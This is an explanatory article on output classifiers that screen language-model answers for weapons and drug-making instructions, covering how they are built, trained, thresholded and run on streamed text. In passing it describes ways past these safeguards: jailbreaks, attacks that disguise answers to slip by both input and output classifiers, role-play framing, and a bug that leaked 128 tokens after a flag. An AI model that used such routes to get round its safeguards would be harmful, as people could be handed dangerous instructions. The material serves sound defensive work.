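# Output classifiers that block dangerous instructions, and how their confidence thresholds are set

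## What an output classifier is and where it sits

An output classifier is a program that reads what a language model has written and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. When the score passes a set limit, the system around the classifier usually blocks the text, but sometimes sends it to a slower, more careful check. The classifier is usually a language model itself, but users do not see what it writes. It does not alter the guarded model, the language model whose inputs and outputs it checks.

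Early classifiers of this kind were built to detect hate speech, sexual content and self-harm. Since 2025 some large developers have also built them to detect usable instructions for serious harm, above all for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This is difficult mostly because such instructions are rare and much ordinary writing about chemistry and medicine resembles them.

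### One request from start to finish

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a system they built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Suppose a student asks a chatbot guarded by this system why a certain industrial solvent is dangerous to breathe. An input classifier reads the whole prompt before the guarded model writes anything, and lets it through. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every token an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The text streams to the student's screen while the estimate stays under a limit. If the estimate rises above the limit, the system blocks the output mid-answer.

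The output needs its own check because an innocent question can get a bad answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier sees only the answer, so they trained their input classifier to stop prompts that try to disguise the answer.

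A block also depends on the ordinary software that stops the text once the classifier flags it. When outside testers attacked the Anthropic system, one of them seemed to have beaten it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Most conversations about homework or holiday planning should go no further. Text on either subject goes to a second model, a "safety reasoner", which classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, a third component monitors the guarded model's activations (the numbers it computes internally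 while it writes). If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the response until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. A user with a harmless question might notice only a short delay.

Some output classifiers score text without blocking it. For example, OpenAI offers outside developers a moderation service that returns scores for both the prompt and the generated answer. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only once the whole text is available, which is too late to withhold anything the developer has already shown the user. According to the service's guide, developers should treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

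### Refusals, word lists and classifiers

Developers also train the guarded model itself to decline dangerous requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the same network that would have written the answer produces the refusal. If there is no other safeguard, a user only needs to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. With an output classifier in place, the text still has to pass a second model.

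Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the system described above, reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in twenty of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals also got past the classifiers. Anthropic created both the attacks and the defence, and it chose attacks that work well on language models, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use.

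The 14% figure is also out of date as a measure of what refusal training can do. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% with no classifiers running, against 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model because the attacks were designed to break older ones, though half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI still expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model based on deep learning, which is a reason to keep using classifiers. Learned refusals can also weaken between versions. According to the card for the later GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance.

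An output classifier adds more protection to a model's refusals when the two fail on different prompts. If the model fails to refuse one attack in ten and the classifier independently misses one in ten, one in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, the figure stays near one in ten. OpenAI therefore trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, according to the Astra card.

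A keyword filter is much simpler than a classifier and blocks any text that contains a word on its list. But the name of a toxic chemical can appear in a factory's safety sheet, a news report about a spill, a toxicology lecture and a recipe for making the chemical, and only the recipe should be blocked. A filter that looks only for the name must either block all four or allow all four. Even a long list of words misses a recipe that avoids them. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not. To tell such texts apart, a classifier has to respond to what the text would enable a reader to do.

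A classifier trained on examples can still learn to react to keywords. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that early versions of OpenAI's moderation model rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, they used 69,000 artificial examples that applied the same descriptions to different subjects, including people and objects, so that neither the group nor the insult alone was enough for a hateful label. On hateful content, the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (1 is perfect), rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Current tools still have some of this problem. OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

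### Why instructions and not facts

Classifiers that block help with weapons target procedural content, meaning steps, quantities or conditions that help someone carry out a task. They don't target general facts, such as which chemicals are toxic, how they act on the body and which treaties ban them, because any good library covers these and a chatbot that refused to discuss them would be of little use to a chemistry student.

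Sharma and colleagues explain the choice by asking what an untrained person would need from a language model to do something that otherwise takes an expert. The information has to be reliable, because a non-expert usually cannot check a scientific claim. The model has to help with the great majority of the questions that come up, since a long process can fail at any one of them. The answers also have to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure. Answers that are vague, or right only most of the time, are therefore worth much less to a non-expert than they might seem.

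The authors believe these conditions hold, based on published threat models, but do not test them by experiment. Their reasoning is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the obstacle is missing instructions and how much is a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill, which no classifier affects.

OpenAI reached a similar position after examining possible misuse with biology and security experts, according to *Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The company found that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so it gave up on blocking every potentially dangerous question. It looks instead for patterns of prolonged misuse and for the particular steps at which help would be most dangerous. The Astra card lists troubleshooting certain virus experiments and scaling up a restricted process among the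 things OpenAI's classifiers restrict.

This narrows the target, but working scientists also ask for help with troubleshooting, so the target still includes some legitimate research. A single response may also contain only one step of many, which limits what a classifier can detect from it. The Astra card raises the same concern about cyberattacks, where a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts. OpenAI also tracks the behaviour of whole accounts.

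### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the text is to be harmful. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the system blocks a response that scores 0.81 but sends the user one that scores 0.79.

Each item of text is either harmful or legitimate, and the classifier either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of an imaginary million prompts would have each outcome. The base rate (the share of traffic that is harmful) is set at 0.04%, the share of sampled prompts in which Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 2022. The classifier's flagging rates are invented: 95% for harmful prompts and 0.5% for legitimate ones.

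| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (400)** | True positive: 380 | Miss: 20 |
| **Legitimate (999,600)** | False positive: 4,998 | True negative: 994,602 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 380 out of 400. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags, here 4,998 out of 999,600. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, here 5,378 out of a million, or about 0.54%.

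With a false positive rate of 0.5%, only 7% of the flagged prompts are harmful, because legitimate prompts outnumber harmful ones by about 2,500 to 1. If the false positive rate fell to 0.05% and nothing else changed, the classifier would flag about 880 prompts, 43% of them harmful. A statement that a classifier catches 95% of harmful text therefore means little without the false positive rate and the base rate.

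Accuracy, the share of all items the classifier gets right, is even less informative. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99.96% accurate on this traffic. Markov and colleagues ran into the same problem when auditing their human labellers, and they stopped drawing audit samples at random. For each category, they took ten samples labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%.

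### From moderation tools to dedicated classifiers

On 10 August 2022, OpenAI launched its Moderation endpoint, a free service for developers who build on its models. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a check for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. It had no separate category for instructions for making weapons or drugs. OpenAI later moved the service to a model based on GPT-4o, and the current version has an "illicit" category for advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, with a subcategory for cases that involve violence or obtaining a weapon.

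In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta published the weights so that anyone could run or retrain it. Inan and colleagues argued that the moderation tools then available did not distinguish user prompts from model responses, and that each enforced one fixed policy. Llama Guard takes its policy as part of its input, so a developer can rewrite the categories without retraining the model. The categories included illegal weapons and controlled substances, but these had few training examples. Of 13,997 labelled responses, 222 fell under weapons and 581 under controlled substances, and a quarter of the set was reserved for evaluation.

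Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, dealt with that shortage by using a language model to generate examples from a constitution, a set of written rules listing forbidden and permitted content. The system also had a narrower purpose than its predecessors. It was built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Running it increased the computation required by 23.7%.

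Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes a successor with two changes. First, a check of the guarded model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. Second, the stronger classifier is an exchange classifier, which scores a response together with the prompt that produced it, so it can catch harmful answers that look innocent alone. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1% to compute.

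Similar designs now appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers, and says that OpenAI first used activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. Both companies thus use much the same arrangement, in which a check that needs little compute runs on everything and a more compute-intensive one runs on what the first flags. Both also use the classifiers in addition to refusal training. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of preparing the model for release, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as successive layers against cyber abuse.

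## Defining forbidden instructions and building training data

To train a classifier to recognize a category such as "instructions for making weapons", the developer must define what the category includes, gather texts that fall inside and outside it, and label each one. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. If the definition is vague or has an odd exception, the labels and the finished classifier will have the same fault.

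### Where weapons, explosives and drugs fall

Llama Guard 4, the 2025 version of Meta's guard model, sorts harmful text into 14 categories. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the categories are based on a public list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks. CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives come under "Indiscriminate Weapons". Drug crimes, fraud, theft and hacking come under "Non-Violent Crimes". So does making an unlicensed firearm, because the category covers the crime of making the gun, not what someone later does with it.

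OpenAI's free moderation service has broader categories. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, gives shoplifting as its example of an "illicit" act. Drugs, explosives and CBRN weapons have no category of their own, so a developer can't use the illicit score alone to be lenient about shoplifting and strict about drug recipes.

Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, classifies instructions for making, acquiring or using weapons as "Violent" and unauthorized drug production as "Non-violent Illegal Acts" (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). "Violent" also includes depictions of violence, so a battle scene in a novel could get the same label as instructions for building a weapon.

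The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published is much narrower. Its harmful half covers acquisition, production and some later stages, mainly for chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. Its harmless half includes building guns, making bombs and hacking, because the classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Other safeguards, such as the model's own refusals, have to deal with the rest.

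| | Weapons | Explosives | Drug manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 4** | CBRN under Indiscriminate Weapons, unlicensed firearms under Non-Violent Crimes | High-yield explosives under Indiscriminate Weapons | Non-Violent Crimes |
| **OpenAI moderation** | Illicit/violent | No category of their own | No category of its own |
| **Qwen3Guard** | Violent | Not named, but explosive weapons fit Violent | Non-violent Illegal Acts |
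| **Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution** | Chemical weapons harmful, guns harmless | Bombs harmless | Outside the harmful rules unless it involves a listed chemical |

A trained model also may not follow the written definition of a category. In the sample code on Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, the model labels a one-line question about making a bomb as Indiscriminate Weapons. The written category covers only high-yield explosives, and the question doesn't mention the bomb's size. If this is an error, it matters to a developer who sends suspected mass-casualty weapons requests to a human reviewer and blocks other unsafe requests, but not to one who blocks everything unsafe.

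The amount of available data affects the categories too. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) described small classifiers that run without a graphics processor. They merged 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories, and combined weapons with violent crime partly because public datasets had too few weapons examples for a separate category. They put drug offenses under "illicit acts" with fraud and cybercrime. A similar list from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, puts drug crimes under "nonphysical hazards". Readers can learn little about how seriously a developer takes drug manufacture from its place on such a list.

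These differences make it hard to compare classifiers. Meta leaves competitors' models out of its results because they typically follow other policies, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues say they couldn't score several other guard models against their own because the categories differed. If one classifier blocks a bomb recipe and another lets it through, the second may have made a mistake, or it may not have been designed to block bomb recipes.

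### Where the examples come from

After defining the categories, the developer needs thousands of examples of each, and real ones are scarce. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a cycle that starts with real text stripped of identifying details. The cycle uses active learning, which selects for labelling the items that should improve the current model most. Experts then annotate examples, and synthetic text fills particular gaps. This approach suits a company with a lot of traffic.

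The Qwen Team relied more heavily on generated text. Its training set has over 1.19 million examples, some from human annotators and some synthetic. The team divided its policy into detailed topics, wrote a few starting prompts for each and used language models to generate more, sometimes from a chosen keyword. To keep the classifier from reacting to single words, it also paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

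Unsafe answers were harder to get, because models with safety training rarely write them. The Qwen Team therefore used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to act as assistants. It also collected the written reasoning of newer models, since harmful content can appear there as well as in the final answer. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a validation set labelled by people, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught.

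Using a model to label the data is cheap, but the new classifier also learns the labelling model's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They chose it after a comparison of candidate models, where it had the highest F1 averaged over categories, but that score was only 0.517. For some collections of prompts that are harmful by construction, they changed its "safe" labels to "unsafe", a correction that is only possible where the right label is already known.

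### Anthropic's pipeline

A language model can write training examples from a constitution, as in the system that Sharma and colleagues built. Each example gets its label from the rule used to write it, so people don't have to read and judge each one. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule, generate more text and retrain. The published account describes the main steps clearly but leaves out some details to protect the system.

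The first step is to write the rules. The harmless half of the rules covers ordinary chemistry, such as school laboratory work and the properties of cleaning products, as well as harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry and harmless subjects of every sort. Some entries, such as "scaling up production of agriculture" and "ordering a product on Amazon", look like innocent versions of the harmful rules and serve the same purpose as Qwen's cake example.

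A helpful-only model, a language model trained to be useful without the usual training to avoid harm, then writes questions covering the categories. For each question, it writes both harmful and harmless answers. Both kinds matter because if every answer to a chemical-weapons question were harmful, the output classifier could do well in training just by recognizing the subject.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removes refusals from the training data. If they stayed in the data with the label "harmful", the classifier would learn to block the guarded model's refusals. Sharma and colleagues describe filtering out refusals and off-topic answers as crucial.

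Next, the researchers alter the surviving examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, place them under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Each altered example keeps its original label, since a harmful answer is still harmful in French. But a transformation can damage the text enough that the label no longer fits. For their test prompts, the researchers check for this by comparing the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original, and they drop prompts whose two answers have too little in common.

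The researchers also add harmless text that no one wrote to fit a rule. Anthropic collected this text from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations. Chatbot users ask about thousands of things that nobody would think to put in a constitution, and without this text, the harmless examples in the training data would include only the kinds the developers had thought of.

For the first version of the system, which outside testers attacked, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Adding these invented attacks improved that version's performance. The researchers left them out of the later chemical-weapons version because of the results of their tests on the training data.

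### What happened when parts of the data changed

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the system and retrained it to see what that part contributed. In one, they removed all the text generated from the harmless rules but kept the general pool of ordinary text. The full training set raised robustness by over 40% compared with this reduced set.

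Harmless training examples help a classifier catch harmful text because the developer has to limit false positives. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about cleaning products, the developer has to set a high threshold to avoid blocking them, and some real weapons instructions then score below it. A classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry text gives such questions lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold and block more of the real instructions.

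The researchers then removed one group of harmless rules at a time. Removing ordinary chemistry, harmful subjects outside chemistry, or harmless subjects outside chemistry made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single group mattered most to both the input and output classifiers. The effect of removing subjects outside chemistry suggests that a classifier trained without them relies partly on cues such as a threatening tone or a set of numbered steps.

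Another experiment compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as starting points for the classifiers: the base version, one with safety training, and one with further training to be only helpful. The base version did best. Sharma and colleagues think this is because safety training has already taught a model what to treat as harmful. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can follow a rule about chemical weapons alone. The helpful-only version also did worse than the base version, which fits the view that any strong earlier training interferes with training the classifier.

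The invented attacks came with "benign" counterparts, but preliminary experiments showed that many of these were too close to the categories the constitution forbids. They made the training data noisier, so Anthropic left the whole set out. Harmless chemistry questions are also close to the boundary, but including them clearly helped, probably because their labels were correct. A question about school chemistry is definitely harmless, even if it shares many words with a dangerous one. An attack prompt with a slightly softened request may or may not be harmless, but the classifier is given a definite label either way.

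More training data and more kinds of transformation also generally improved performance. In preliminary work, the researchers lowered false positives by finding subjects that an earlier version blocked too often, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining. This is probably the most practical finding for developers, because they can turn user complaints into training data.

All of this evidence comes from one company, and the detailed ablations cover one set of chemical-weapons rules. Sharma and colleagues also say they have not tested all of their practical advice in controlled experiments. The 40% gain from harmless rules is large enough that some benefit probably carries over to other subjects, though the size of the gain may differ.

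### Texts that are hard to label

Dual-use research could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. Anthropic's rules deal with it mostly by ignoring who is asking. They cover any conversation about producing a Schedule 1 chemical, so a researcher at a licensed defence laboratory and a would-be poisoner get the same result. The rule is crude but workable, because a reader can usually tell from the text which chemical it concerns. It also does limited damage to ordinary science as long as the list of chemicals stays short.

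Drug manufacture has no equally simple test. A pharmaceutical chemist and an illegal producer may want the same procedure for the same substance and differ only in whether they have a licence. Qwen3Guard's category covers "unauthorized" production and Llama Guard's covers drug "crimes", but the text of an answer rarely shows whether the reader is authorized. A labeller has to guess from details such as a quality-control department, which suggests licensed production, or a garage, which suggests illegal production. Users can easily supply or omit these details. Anthropic's harmless rules allow explanations of the chemistry behind common medications, which helps a pharmacology student but doesn't settle when synthesis instructions should be allowed.

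Harm reduction is advice that makes drug use less dangerous for people who are going to use drugs anyway, such as which substances not to combine. None of the four sets of categories mentions it, so small differences in wording matter. The Llama Guard 4 card gives "creating or using regulated substances" as its example of a drug crime, and someone could argue that safety advice enables use. Meta's separate documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, gives the example "creating or trafficking narcotics", which doesn't mention use. Developers can rewrite Llama Guard's categories, so a drug charity could say that safety advice is allowed, but it would still have to test whether the model follows the new wording.

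Historical writing is easier to classify because Anthropic counts very basic or vague information about chemical weapons as harmless, which covers most accounts of gas attacks in the First World War. A historian's exact explanation of how a wartime factory worked may still be blocked. Anthropic doesn't exempt fiction, and its instructions for the input classifier warn that a user may hide a harmful request in role-play. A thriller can say that a character made a poison without explaining how, but a working method is just as useful to a reader when it appears in a character's speech. The same instructions tell the classifier to flag any dialogue too garbled to understand.

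In most of these cases, a labeller has to separate the topic of a text from the procedure in it. The labeller again judges what the text would enable a reader to do, but no natural boundary separates general chemistry from instructions. An answer can name a type of reaction, then the materials, then the conditions, and become a little more useful with each sentence.

Weak evidence suggests that classifiers recognize instructions less reliably than topics. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.875 for violence, which covers depictions, and 0.725 for illicit/violent, which covers advice and instruction. It was 0.841 for self-harm in general and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Rarity could explain much of the gap, because this measure tends to be lower for rarer categories even when the classifier is equally good at recognizing them. Every subcategory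 in OpenAI's results scores below its parent, including threats and graphic violence, which have nothing to do with instructions.

### How far labellers agree

Two careful people can read the same policy and label a text differently, but most training sets record only one answer. The Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. To find such cases, it split its data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. The team gives contradictory accounts of which proportion makes a model strict. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked a text as controversial if the two models disagreed.

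Qwen3Guard lets developers treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 90.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. On OpenAI's published moderation prompts, loose mode did better, scoring 77.6 against 66.5 for strict mode. Since the model was the same, the people who built the two datasets must have defined unsafe content differently. A classifier can therefore lose more than ten points on a test because its policy differs from the one behind the test's labels.

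The gap was much smaller for responses. Across seven datasets, the same model's strict and loose scores never differed by more than 2.4 points, plausibly because labellers have to guess a user's intent from a prompt, while a response shows what the user would get. This is encouraging for output classifiers, but the datasets cover many kinds of harm, so a small overall difference could hide much larger disagreements about drug synthesis or dual-use biology.

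The Qwen results also don't measure how often two people agree, because the F1 above 0.9 compares a vote among models with one set of human labels, and the controversial label comes from disagreement between models. When Anthropic generates synthetic examples from a rule, the labels follow automatically, but somebody still had to decide what the rule should say. An error by one labeller usually affects a few texts, whereas a mistaken rule in a constitution can affect every example generated from it.

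The most detailed evidence here is about chemical weapons, where Sharma and colleagues published both their rules and the effects of changing them. They mention the manufacture of illegal substances at scale as a reason for building such defences, but their tests concerned CBRN weapons. The other systems mostly treat drug manufacture as part of a larger category. OpenAI reports a single figure, 0.747, for all illicit advice. Meta averages over 13 categories and reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of unsafe English responses in its own test. Neither figure separately measures how well the model recognizes drug recipes.

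## How a classifier scores a response as it is written

A guard model such as Llama Guard usually reads a finished response and writes "safe" or "unsafe", adding the category of harm if the response is unsafe. An adjustable threshold requires a numerical score, and the developer can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

### From a written verdict to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the model is to write that token. To score a response, the developer looks only at the logits of the two label tokens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give a general formula, which for two labels becomes:

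$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here z stands for a logit and e is about 2.718. If the logit is 3.2 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", the score is 24.5 / (24.5 + 4.5), or about 0.85. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 10.2 and 8.5 would give the same score. Equal logits give 0.5, so a developer who accepts the more likely word is using a threshold of 0.5. The formula also works for guard models that answer "yes" or "no", and it can score a prompt if the response is left empty. The score is always between 0 and 1, but it may be a poor estimate of the real chance of harm.

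### Why streaming needs a different classifier

A guard model that needs the whole response doesn't suit a chatbot that streams its answers. The developer has to either hold each answer back until it is complete, which makes the user wait, or check it when the user may already have read it.

According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), some tools instead run an ordinary guard model on the unfinished text as if it were complete. But guard models trained only on finished responses haven't learned to judge partial ones. A sentence that begins "To make this compound, you would first need" might continue as a recipe, a textbook overview or a refusal. The paper provides 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with labels on individual tokens, for training classifiers on unfinished text. Repeated checks also take a lot of computation if the guard model has to write out a verdict each time.

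### The value head

For their output classifier, Sharma and colleagues add a value head to a language model. At each token, the model holds a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single number, z. A standard function, the sigmoid, turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

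This is the two-label formula with z in place of the difference between the logits. The classifier processes each new token only once, because it keeps its calculations for earlier tokens and doesn't have to write a verdict.

The score is a forecast of whether the complete response will be harmful. During training, the classifier sees a response of T tokens with one label, y, which is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. It makes a prediction, p, after every token, and training reduces this loss (a measure of error):

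$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_{T'})$$

The sum is the total error across all the predictions. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a harmful response and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the response is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss used to train language models. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularization, which makes the model less likely to fit its training examples too narrowly, and λ sets the weight of this term.

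This loss gives every token the label of the whole response, including tokens in a harmless introduction. Suppose a fraction q of the training responses with a certain opening turn harmful later. If the classifier gives that opening a score of p, the average cross-entropy there is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. If half of these responses turn harmful, training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor system, objects that the opening itself is harmless. A score of 0.5 is correct as a forecast for the training data, but harmful responses are much rarer in real traffic, so ordinary openings can get scores that are too high.

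One alternative is to label each token by whether the harm has started. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an openly available guard model trained this way. Tokens before the first harmful passage count as safe and all later ones as unsafe, and the 16 tokens on either side of the change get extra weight. This training does not teach the classifier to penalize a harmless introduction, but it also does not teach it to stop a response before the harm begins.

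*Predict, Don't React* (2026) argues for forecasting with a classifier, StreamGuard, that learns to predict how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished response are. Training it this way doesn't require anyone to mark exactly where the harm starts. In the paper's tests, StreamGuard stopped more responses in time and missed fewer unsafe ones than a comparable classifier trained on marked boundaries. This supports forecasting where early stops matter most, although a forecast can block a response that would have stayed harmless.

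### The highest score so far

A streaming system can't undo a decision to stop. If one token in a harmless answer scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the system cuts off the rest of the answer, even if every other token scores 0.05. This mistake adds little to the ordinary training loss, because it is one bad prediction among hundreds of good ones.

Sharma and colleagues therefore use the cumulative maximum, the highest score up to the current token, as the prediction during training:

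$$p_{T'} = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_{\tau})$$

Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.9 at token 100 of a harmless 500-token answer. If the loss uses each token's own score, that 0.9 adds one large error. If the loss uses the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far, the prediction stays at 0.9 or higher from token 100 to the end, so the same score adds 401 large errors. Training with the cumulative maximum therefore teaches the classifier to raise its score only when it is confident that the response will be harmful.

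The drawback is that each prediction now depends on a single earlier token, the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier only through that token, which can make the process unstable. Sharma and colleagues solve this by starting with the ordinary scores and switching gradually:

$$p_{T'} = (1 - \omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_{\tau})$$

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the current token scores 0.2 and the highest score so far is 0.6, the prediction is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.4 when ω is 0.5, and 0.6 when ω is 1.

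The switch matters only for training. Once the classifier is in use, the system stops at the same token either way, because the maximum score first passes the threshold when an individual score first does.

### An example with invented scores

Imagine a bookshop chatbot with a classifier that blocks any response revealing the end of a mystery novel. The classifier's threshold is 0.80. A customer asks what a novel is about. A real classifier would score every token, but the table gives one score per phrase.

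| Next phrase | Score | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|
| "The story opens at a country house," | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "where a guest dies at dinner." | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| "The detective suspects the gardener," | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "who has a good alibi." | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| "In the last chapter," | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "we learn that the killer was" | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The score rises when the answer names a suspect and falls when it continues like an ordinary summary. The score passes the threshold at "we learn that the killer was", and the system stops the answer before the name appears. With a threshold of 0.90, the customer would probably have seen the name. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would have stopped the answer at "In the last chapter," even if it had continued "everything is explained, but I won't spoil it".

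Some systems require more than one high score. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Requiring two tokens at the lower limit keeps a single moderately high score from ending a harmless answer. The higher limit for one token is meant to catch very short harmful answers, which a rule requiring a long run of high scores could not catch. If each phrase in the table were a token, this rule would not stop the response at 0.88, because the score before it was only 0.67. It would wait for the next token, the killer's name.

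### What gets out before the stop

A classifier can correctly flag a response after the model has already written something harmful. To measure how often this happened, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts on their chemical-weapons system, which blocked 96.70% of the attempts. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the response at the first token where the classifier's score exceeded the threshold. A language model then compared the shortened response with an answer from a model without safeguards. It classified 117 of the shortened responses as harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

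Late stops were probably a smaller problem than complete misses, since the system failed to block 3.3% of the attempts. But the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier blocked, which never reached the output classifier. Among the responses that the output classifier cut, the share with harmful text must therefore have been higher than 1.17%. The result also depends on how much detail the grading model counted as harmful.

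The test assumed that the text stops exactly where the classifier flags it, which wasn't true of the earlier system with the 128-token error. That many tokens is roughly a hundred English words, enough for a short set of instructions. A test of the classifier's scores alone would have missed the problem, because the classifier had flagged the text, so developers also need to check what reaches the user's screen.

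Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text if even a small leak is unacceptable. Suppose the system always keeps the latest 20 tokens off the screen. If the classifier flags the response 15 tokens after the harm begins, the system can delete the harmful part before anyone sees it. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, the text would appear 0.4 seconds late. That delay seems short enough to accept for the most dangerous subjects, but holding back text doesn't prevent a leak if the classifier needs more than 20 tokens to recognize the harm.

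### Reading the response with its prompt

The sentence "Yes, twice that amount is fine" is harmless if the question was about flour but possibly dangerous if it was about sleeping tablets. A classifier that is given only the response can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's first system relied on its input classifier to stop prompts that exploit this weakness by getting the model to disguise its answer, but Cunningham and colleagues found in later tests that some attacks got past both the input and output classifiers.

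Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the guarded model writes, the classifier checks the response in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. The system stores the calculations for the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process it again for each batch. An exchange classifier could also run alongside an output classifier, but Anthropic tested it alone.

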